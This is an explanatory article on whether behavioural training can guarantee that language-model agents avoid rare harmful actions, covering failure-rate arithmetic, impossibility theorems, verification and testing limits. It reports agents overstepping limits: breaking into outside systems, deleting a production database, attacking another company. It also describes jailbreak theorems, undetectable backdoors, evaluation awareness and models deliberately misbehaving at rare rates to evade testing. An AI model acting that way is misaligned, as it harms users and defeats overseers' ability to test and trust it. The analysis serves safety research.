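# Can behavioural training guarantee that language-model agents will not take rare harmful actions?

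## What behavioural training does and what a guarantee would have to say

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages and changing files. Firms are already connecting such agents to email, customer records and payment systems, according to Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026). Developers train the models to avoid harmful actions, and tests show that this training makes those actions less frequent. Researchers and developers disagree about how far the training can be relied on when a harmful action is rare but would cause serious harm if it happened even once.

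### How a run unfolds

An agent consists of a model and a harness. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) defines the harness as the non-model infrastructure that connects the model to the world. A run begins when the harness passes the model a text containing its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to list the accounts in a database. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the text. The model then produces the next step from this longer text, and the process repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness stops the run.

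This can happen with no person present. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of runs in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The models alternated between reasoning and tool calls for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, without any human turn.

From here on, a harmful action means one that has serious or irreversible bad effects and that the agent's principals (the people or organisations it acts for) did not authorise. You can rarely tell from a command's text alone whether running it would be harmful. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes user number 7731. Running it is right if an administrator asked for that account to be deleted, but harmful if the instruction came from a web page the agent retrieved. A single harmful action can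 do great damage. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) relays a founder's account of a coding agent that deleted his company's production database and all its backups with one call.

### What the training changes

A model first learns from a very large body of writing how to continue text. Behavioural training then shapes what the model does through examples, rewards or written principles. No outside mechanism enforces the result.

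In supervised training, people or another model write examples of the conduct the developer wants, such as an agent stopping to ask before it deletes anything. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable in those contexts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to give each output a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. The algorithm then adjusts the language model towards outputs with high scores. When another AI system makes the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents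 fail, notes that reward models trained on short interactions may not generalise to long ones.

Reward can also come directly from the outcome of a task. Anthropic describes training environments in which it makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model is rewarded only if it accepts the failure and does not try to get round the obstacle.

In Constitutional AI, the best-known version of training on written principles, the developer writes a set of norms and trains the model to criticise and revise its own outputs against them. Developers freely combine behavioural training methods, and the methods overlap, since a written principle can supply the standard for AI feedback and a revised output can serve as a supervised example.

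Behavioural training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually samples from those probabilities. Training can make a destructive command very improbable in the contexts it covered. In other contexts, the command's probability depends on how the model generalises. This is why distribution shift matters so much here, meaning a difference between the situations in which a developer trained or tested a model and those in which the model is used.

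Developers have reported such shifts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring. In a September essay covered in The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that as models grow more capable, they operate in environments less and less like those of their training, where they can fail to apply the values they were taught and people may have no good way to be sure beforehand how they will act.

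### Failure rates, common and rare

The failure rate is the share of runs in which a harmful action occurs, over a named distribution of situations. (Sometimes the unit is the single action instead of the run, and the difference matters, as the arithmetic below shows.) The conditional failure rate is the failure rate within one kind of situation, however seldom that situation arises. If the situations are sorted into kinds that do not overlap and together cover everything, the two are linked by a sum:

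overall failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(harmful action given situation)

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 80% of the time in one particular situation and never in any other, and that situation comes up once in 100,000 runs. The overall failure rate is 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.000008, or 8 failures per million runs.

If the developer tests the agent on 1,000 runs drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the situation comes up even once is about 1%. With 10,000 runs it is still under 10%, and the developer would need around 69,000 runs for an even chance of seeing it. An ordinary test set will therefore probably not contain the situation, and the agent will pass with a perfect score. That score is accurate for the situations tested, but it gives almost no information about the one situation where the agent is dangerous.

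A conditional failure rate of 80% may look like a number chosen for effect. It isn't far-fetched: in a simulated reconstruction of one of its incidents, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and the company does not know how often the conditions that bring them out arise in deployment. In terms of the sum, that experiment estimates the second factor and leaves the first one blank. (It estimates the second factor somewhat pessimistically, too, because an automated auditor was actively trying to elicit bad behaviour.)

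Two agents with the same overall failure rate can also perform very differently in deployment. Suppose a second agent fails 8 times per million runs in every kind of situation. On the original distribution, its overall rate is the same as the first agent's. A new customer then deploys both, and the rare situation comes up once in every 100 of the customer's runs. The second agent still fails 8 times per million, but the first now fails 8,000 times per million, although its parameters have not changed. Behavioural training acts on the conditional failure rates, while how often each situation arises depends mostly on who uses the agent and for what, and sometimes on an attacker who deliberately seeks out the bad case.

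A model that rarely fails can still fail many times if it takes enough actions. At one failure per million actions, a billion actions produce 1,000 failures on average, whether the failures are independent or clustered. At the same rate, a test of 10,000 actions would have a 99% chance of finding no failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation might use thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day.

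Long runs also add to the exposure. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and a run consists of 1,000 actions, about one run in 1,000 will contain a harmful action. A rate that sounds negligible per action may therefore be unacceptable per run, so a quoted rate is nearly useless unless readers know which of the two it measures.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People use the word for at least three different things, and a good part of the disagreement about training comes from sliding between them.

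The weakest is a good test record, meaning that the agent behaved well in nearly all of the cases tested. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that such a record is not security, because a 5% attack success rate is not reassuring if one success can leak credentials or corrupt experimental results. Even without an attacker, as in the example above, the record covers only the cases in the test set, which probably did not include the dangerous one.

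A statistical guarantee is a stronger claim. It puts an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence, but only for the distribution that was sampled. A developer might draw a very large number of runs at random from last month's traffic and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than 10 runs per million. That would be enough for many purposes. But the agent in the example meets this bound, at 8 failures per million, and the bound would badly mislead the customer who encounters the bad situation in one in every hundred runs.

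*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what else a developer must establish before relying on such a number. The sketch concerns a system trained through debate, a game in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The developer must defend four claims: training has come close to an equilibrium of the game; at such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; the error rate will not drift past a set limit, ε, during deployment; and the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε. The last claim is difficult to defend when rare errors can be catastrophic, because it depends on how much harm a single error can do. An error rate of one in a million may be harmless if every error is a badly worded email, but intolerable if any error can wipe a hospital's records.

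A guarantee by construction, by contrast, is enforced by the system around the model, and it holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the enforcing parts work. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent writes its intended actions as code in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and a type checker examines the code before it runs. The checker rejects code that forges access rights or produces effects beyond its budget, whether a careful engineer wrote it or a misaligned model hallucinated it. In the sum, a rule like this sets the conditional failure rate for a class of actions to zero in every situation, including ones nobody thought of.

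Someone has to specify the "class of actions" that the rule forbids. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* names making that specification complete as the main challenge, because it is difficult to anticipate every unsafe class of action in open-ended work. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can send a ruinous one without breaking any rule about databases.

For a rare action with high stakes, a guarantee would have to either bound the conditional failure rate in the situations that matter, including situations missing from the test set, or make the action impossible. Hardly anyone claims that a complete proof of either kind is available for an AI system deployed in the real world. In a set of argument sketches from 2024, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and proposed to aim for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by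 evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Ideally, the argument would end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### The positions in dispute

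Any safety case for an agent has to give behavioural training some amount of credit, and the dispute is over how much.

Some researchers argue that training cannot provide the guarantee, so limits outside the model must. Li and Zhao make the most uncompromising case for this. They reason that training a model to refuse works for harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. The harm of an action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted, and they hold that the model cannot see what was granted, so training on inputs and outputs can teach it only surface cues. They cite a test in which a model trained to reject injected instructions deleted a user account in 78% of attacks phrased as routine quality checks, while the same model without that training refused. Their remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent holds only the permissions its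 task needs, enforced by a mechanical check before each action. They even take the result as a reason to remove defences from the model.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* reaches a similar conclusion and criticises the balance of research. From the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, it estimates that there are 8 to 12 times as many papers on training-time alignment as on the deployment harness. Support for outside limits extends well beyond these papers. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Observer, its first recommendation is that organisations developing, testing or deploying such systems immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems".

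Others point out that containment fails too. The test environments in Anthropic's incidents should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them one. Although Anthropic accepts that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, it concludes that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of several necessary layers, and that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail." On this view, the model itself has to behave well because its conduct may be the only safeguard left. Pachocki similarly writes in his essay that future systems must keep to human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them. Neither he nor Anthropic claims to have achieved this, and Anthropic describes training the extremely powerful models of the future to be robustly aligned as an unsolved technical challenge.

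A third position is that both training and enforcement are needed, and the debate is over how much to rely on each. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* insists on enforcement but also argues that training and authorisation solve different problems and that neither can replace the other. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the balance changes over a model's life. During research, when the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", it relies on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach), and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. As a model gains broader access in deployment, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. OpenAI also warns against relying on sandboxing alone, a lesson it draws from the July 2026 incident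 in which its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

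## Mathematical arguments about worst-case behaviour

Several theorems come close to showing that training never removes a harmful action completely, though at least one recent result suggests that it can. If it were proved that training never does, the case for limits outside the model would need little further evidence. But all of these results depend on assumptions that a real language-model agent may not meet.

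### Every output has some probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a vector b from the text so far and compares it with a stored vector h_i for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these comparisons into probabilities:

p(i | b) = exp(b · h_i) / Σ_j exp(b · h_j)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. So does every sequence of tokens, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. A command that wipes a database is one such sequence, and no amount of training can bring its softmax probability to zero. (Many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which does create true zeros, though nobody picks those zeros with harm in mind.)

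This argument applies to every possible output, including a book-length, irrelevant answer to a question about the weather. The dispute is about how likely harmful actions are, and the softmax formula alone doesn't determine that. Suppose a destructive command is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. The whole command then has a probability of 10^−60, so it would almost certainly never appear in a billion attempts a day for a century, which is fewer than 10^14 attempts. The real probability could be far higher, because the later tokens of a command are easy to predict once the model has begun it.

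Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked the harder question of whether some input makes a chosen output nearly certain. Their proof for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, relies on its structure. Each part of a modern transformer normalises its input x to LN(x), applies a function f and adds the result to x, giving g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x. Normalisation keeps LN(x) within a fixed distance of the origin, so f(LN(x)) cannot exceed some maximum size. An input x produces a target output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps every point of a large enough ball back into the ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is an input that produces y. The proof works for any continuous f, so it still applies after training changes f.

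These inputs are vectors of arbitrary real numbers, but a user, or a web page that an agent reads, can supply only tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that their theorems do not directly cover prompts. They add that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it, and that an attacker has to know the desired output in advance. This makes the attack fairly pointless for harmful text, which the attacker would already have. They consider the risk more severe for physical actions, such as the path of a drone. An agent's tool calls seem closer to physical actions, because the command that deletes a database is short and widely known.

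### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

The best-known theorem in this area concerns prompts made of ordinary text. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) start by giving every sentence s a score B(s) between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour. A model's behaviour expectation after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it produces. "Behaviour expectation bounds" are limits on how far prompts can push this average.

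They then assume that the model's distribution over texts, P, is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and good training makes it tiny. Two further conditions apply. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The components must also stay distinguishable, so that in text drawn from P₋, the log of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and under P₊ averages more than some fixed β. Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

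(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof mainly uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing in the bad component are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If an attacker forms s by drawing n sentences from P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than βn, and at least one possible draw must reach that average. In such a draw, each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, so the bad component outweighs the good one after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The remaining terms in the formula cover the extra text needed to bring the score within ε of γ.

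The length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so even large reductions in α give limited protection. For models in Meta's Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 30, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the attacker needs about 3.4 sentences. Further training that made α a million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. Sampling a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add 0.7. A fixed safety instruction before the user's text does more, since the attacker's prompt must then grow in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also make bad behaviour less likely, so the attacker has to write more.

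They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a language model on statements showing the bad behaviour and sampled prompts from it. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are very different from harmful actions such as deleting a database. The estimated β was five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that this training may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

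The theorem depends on a demanding mixture assumption. You can split any distribution into two components, for instance by the source of the training text, but the theorem also requires P₋ to be bad after every prompt and to keep a fixed weight α however long the text becomes. Suppose training has reduced a harmful behaviour without removing it, and the model now produces a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million at every step, regardless of what came before. The probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 10^(−6n), so an always-harmful component could have a weight of at most 10^(−6n), which approaches zero as n grows. No positive α works for all lengths, so the theorem does not apply, and no prompt makes the model more likely to produce a harmful sentence.

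Unlike this model, real models respond strongly to context, which is much of why they are useful, and in the Llama experiment they did so roughly as predicted. But whether a given harmful action belongs to a persistent bad component is an empirical question. Training could also change what the model does after a bad prompt, instead of only lowering α, and then the condition on P₋ would fail.

Newer impossibility results avoid the mixture but need other strong conditions. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) uses the fact that two real-analytic functions (very smooth functions, described near each point by a power series) must agree throughout a connected region if they agree on any open part of it. A model that meets an exact safety requirement on one set of inputs therefore cannot also meet a different exact requirement on a set of benign inputs. The result depends on the requirements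 being exact, because the proof does not rule out a model that misses both by a trivial amount. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that if one adversarial prompt exists, infinitely many do, since an attacker can put a harmless request in front and tell the model to ignore it. This result requires allowing prompts of unlimited length, and it does not show how easy the first adversarial prompt would be to find.

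### What the training data leave open

A finite set of training examples does not determine what a model does on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper compares this to having more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and a process that checks only the sum could return any of them.

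To detect the problem in practice, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, and then stress-tested them on unusual inputs. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently under stress in all the applications they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

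Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained on those images would tend to do the same. With underspecification, retraining with a new seed may produce a different failure, so stress-testing the old model reveals less about the new one than it seems to. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution.

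An agent that behaves well in its training situations could therefore do almost anything outside them. The Sleeper Agents experiments showed, by deliberately building such models, that a model can have a perfect record until a particular phrase triggers bad behaviour. But training favours some of the functions that match the data over others, so the existence of a dangerous one does not make it a likely result. The 2020 study also concerned classifiers and other predictors, which are much simpler than agents. Its findings suggest that developers can push training towards the intended behaviour without losing ordinary performance.

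### Faults that no one can detect

Inspecting a finished network may not reveal a hidden fault. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest firm could sell a customer a classifier with a backdoor, which lets the firm change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the customer cannot detect the backdoor.

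Their simpler method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier, so that a valid signature hidden in the input overrides the normal answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so testing will not reveal the fault. Someone who inspects the network's internals might still notice the signature check.

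The other method hides the fault even from someone who inspects every weight, but it works only for small networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights the algorithm draws at random. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the main version, distinguishing the result from a network trained without tampering would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but no longer changes under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. Later safety training would therefore not remove a fault in such a network.

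The theorem rules out any efficient test that could certify finished networks of this kind by passing honestly trained ones and failing doctored ones, because such a test would tell the two apart. The customer could still ask for proof of how the network was trained, including where the random numbers came from.

The theorem implies much less about a model that nobody tampered with. It does not show that ordinary training ever produces such a fault, and Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish planted faults from weaknesses that arise naturally, which anyone can exploit. It is also somewhat reassuring that the planted faults are hidden, because this means ordinary use rarely hits the bad inputs. If it hit them with any appreciable frequency, testers could find them efficiently by imitating ordinary use.

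*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closest to a result about models that nobody has tampered with. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. A trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network that makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. If the compression is strong enough, even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered networks from unaltered ones. The proof also implies that every unaltered network of this kind has such pairs of inputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find them. So a model can have faults that no feasible search would find, even if nobody planted them. But failing to distinguish two inputs is not in itself a harmful action, and developers of large language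 models normally train the first layer too.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest networks there must contain cryptographically scrambled circuits, which they say makes the networks contrived and far from practical.

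*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the training data cannot install a hidden trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. The attacker teaches the model the trigger through the labels on training examples. If training can learn the trigger condition from some number of these examples, a defender with the same number can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the condition. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no set-up gave a trigger that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger in action, which a developer looking for an unknown fault does not have.

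The cryptographic arguments also apply to some safeguards outside the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under similar assumptions, that for some specially built models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. An external check does not help with those models if it only reads prompts.

### Proving a property of the network itself

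A neural-network verifier takes a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A common method computes bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is the unit's input. If the bounds allow z to be either negative or positive, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately. With k such units, it may have to check up to 2^k combinations of cases.

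Network size therefore severely limits verification. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but only to check that no tiny change to a given image alters the answer. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their possible inputs are harder to cover in a proof. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

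Better software will not remove the difficulty in general. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that accurately estimating the average output of an efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. For example, a model might act catastrophically only on inputs that solve a certain logic puzzle, and it may be infeasible to find out whether any solution exists. A particular trained network could have structure that makes estimation easier, and the centre hopes to use such structure to estimate tail probabilities without proving the estimates correct.

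Even a perfect verifier would need a formal statement of what to prove. "The model never outputs this command" is false for any model that samples from the full softmax, so the statement would instead have to bound the command's probability after every text in some set. Covering one command would not be enough, because an agent can write the same operation into a script and run the script. The same command can also be right or harmful depending on who asked for it, as with the deletion of user number 7731. A full definition of "no harmful action" would therefore have to cover authority expressed in free text and the effects of commands on software outside the neural network. This is one reason several proposals for guarantees apply proofs to the system around the model instead.

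The property could be defined by a program that reads a proposed action and flags catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI model for this job, giving it extra time and letting it question the stronger model about its plan. The centre admits that such a detector might be unable to recognise some catastrophic actions and might raise false alarms over harmless ones. A proof would then show only that the model never triggers the detector. The centre still thinks it is more likely to fail at the estimation problem than at the specification problem.

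Developers can sometimes prove limits on a classifier's worst-case behaviour by modifying the system. Goldwasser and colleagues describe averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which guarantees that small changes to the input cannot greatly change the result, even if the original classifier was built maliciously. This method is poorly suited to an agent that reads text, because a change as small as adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

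### What a worst case implies for ordinary use

The lack of a worst-case guarantee does not in itself disqualify training, because nothing else offers one either. A careful employee may do something terrible if the deception is elaborate enough, and aircraft designers aim for a very low probability of catastrophic failure (by convention, below one in a billion flight hours), not for zero. These comparisons are less convincing as reassurance, because aircraft engineers have evidence for their small number. Models also differ from employees in that an attacker can try millions of prompts on a model that remembers none of the earlier attempts, and a prompt that works on one copy is likely to work on every other copy.

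The more important reply is that a theorem about some possible input doesn't establish how often that input occurs. The framework of Wolf and colleagues allows a rough calculation. A prompt triggers bad behaviour when it is about 1/α times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. If the incoming text came from P₊, the chance of meeting such a prompt would be at most about α, since otherwise the probabilities under P₋ would add up to more than one. At the estimated values of α, that bound is between one in 60 million and one in 10 trillion. So a model that is easy to subvert on purpose could still be very unlikely to meet such a prompt by accident.

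An agent's inputs come from users, web pages and the results of its own tool calls, and nobody knows how often they resemble P₋. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, not at random. Jiang and Haghtalab take the steady supply of successful attacks on language models as a sign that computational difficulty rarely stops attackers in practice.

The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical case that needs no attacker. A model with concealed harmful aims might wait to act on them until it receives an input that its testers cannot produce but that it expects to see in deployment, such as the eventual solution to a cryptographic puzzle. That input would not appear in any of the developer's tests, however many they ran.

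## Testing and estimating very small failure rates

The obvious way to estimate an agent's failure rate is to run it many times and count the failures. Even if it never fails, statisticians can use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run ends in a harmful action with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. One run is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck would be exactly one in twenty:

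(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident consisted of 150 runs. If all had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3/150, or 2%, which still allows one disaster in every 50 runs. With 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, and with 3 million it is one in a million. The agent that fails in one rare situation has an overall failure rate of 8 per million, and a developer would need about 375,000 clean runs to get the bound below that rate.

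The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. The 95% describes the procedure: if the true rate equals the bound, a developer will still see no failures one time in twenty. Raising the confidence level to 99% raises the bound to about 4.6/n. A single observed failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule also gives the amount of testing a deployment needs. If an agent will make N runs in use, p must be below 1/N for the expected number of failures to be less than one. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes 3N test runs without a failure. Keeping the chance of even one failure below 5% takes nearly 60N. A small firm that will use an agent a thousand times a year could conceivably run that many tests, but a company whose model handles a billion requests a day could not.

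### What breaks the rule

Test runs can easily be less independent than they seem. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the scenario largely determines the outcome, the repeats add almost nothing, and 10,000 runs without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. Retesting after a fix creates a subtler dependence. If a developer finds a failure, trains it away and tests again on the same scenarios, the absence of failures in the second round partly reflects the fact that those scenarios helped shape the model.

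The test distribution may also differ from the distribution in use. If no situation arises more than w times as often in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test, so the bound must be multiplied by w. For the new customer in the earlier example, w is 1,000, so 3 million clean runs on the original distribution would support a bound of only one failure per thousand. Developers seldom know w, and no finite w exists if a situation can arise in use but never in the test. Being tested can itself be such a difference, because a model with evaluation awareness may act differently when it detects a test.

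If the person or program reviewing the runs notices only a share s of the harmful actions, the equation becomes (1 − sp)^n = 0.05, and the bound becomes 3/(sn). The bound doubles if the reviewer catches half of the failures, and a bound of one per million becomes ten per million if the reviewer catches a tenth. If the reviewer never recognises some kind of harm, the record gives no bound on that kind, however many runs it covers. The same is true of searches of real use, including one that covered 481 million transcripts.

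Researchers have also found that some frontier models can take an action at a very low rate that they choose, so a clean test record may not put an upper limit on how often a model will deliberately misbehave.

### The limit that software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Designers of software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have often had to show that the probability of failure is between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing this would take.

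They treat software as a fixed program that receives a random stream of inputs. The program either contains a fault or it doesn't, and the randomness comes from the world around it. (For an agent, the random sampling of the model's output adds to this.) If the program fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

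If a system has a 10^−9 probability of failing in ten hours, its failures are on average about ten billion hours apart. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli then examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model, which predicts the failure rate of the latest version of a program from the history of its repairs. In one data set they reanalysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to about 0.0008 after six. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a line, and extending that line predicts that the program will reach the required rate, about 3 × 10^−15 per input, after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000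 years of testing. The prediction also depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

Butler and Finelli argue that running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their answers does not solve this problem. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one in 10 billion. But they argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take the place of experiments. I can see no reason why an agent and a second model that checks its actions would be exempt from this objection, particularly if the two learned from similar data.

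*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence: testing, growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the ultra-high levels that some systems need. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

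Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing. Agents have a little of this advantage, because a developer can run many copies at once. Three million runs of ten hours each would support a bound of one in a million. Those runs would take 10,000 parallel copies about four months, which is expensive but imaginable. A bound of one in a billion would take the same 10,000 copies more than 340 years.

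### Forecasting from near misses

If a test samples each prompt once, counting failures will usually not distinguish a prompt that produces bad behaviour once in 50 samples from one that produces it once in a trillion, because both will usually give a harmless answer. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* instead uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given input produces a given behaviour when the model's output is sampled.

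The method starts with a small sample of prompts and measures the elicitation probability p of each. It then converts each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the far tail has a simple shape. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

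log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion gives the corresponding elicitation probability:

Q(n) = exp(−exp((log n + b)/a))

This means that the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern holds, it will be 4.5 for the worst prompt in 10,000, about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000 and about 2.5 for the worst in a million. That last prompt would produce the behaviour about once in 340 attempts, although a tester who sampled each of the original 1,000 prompts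 once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

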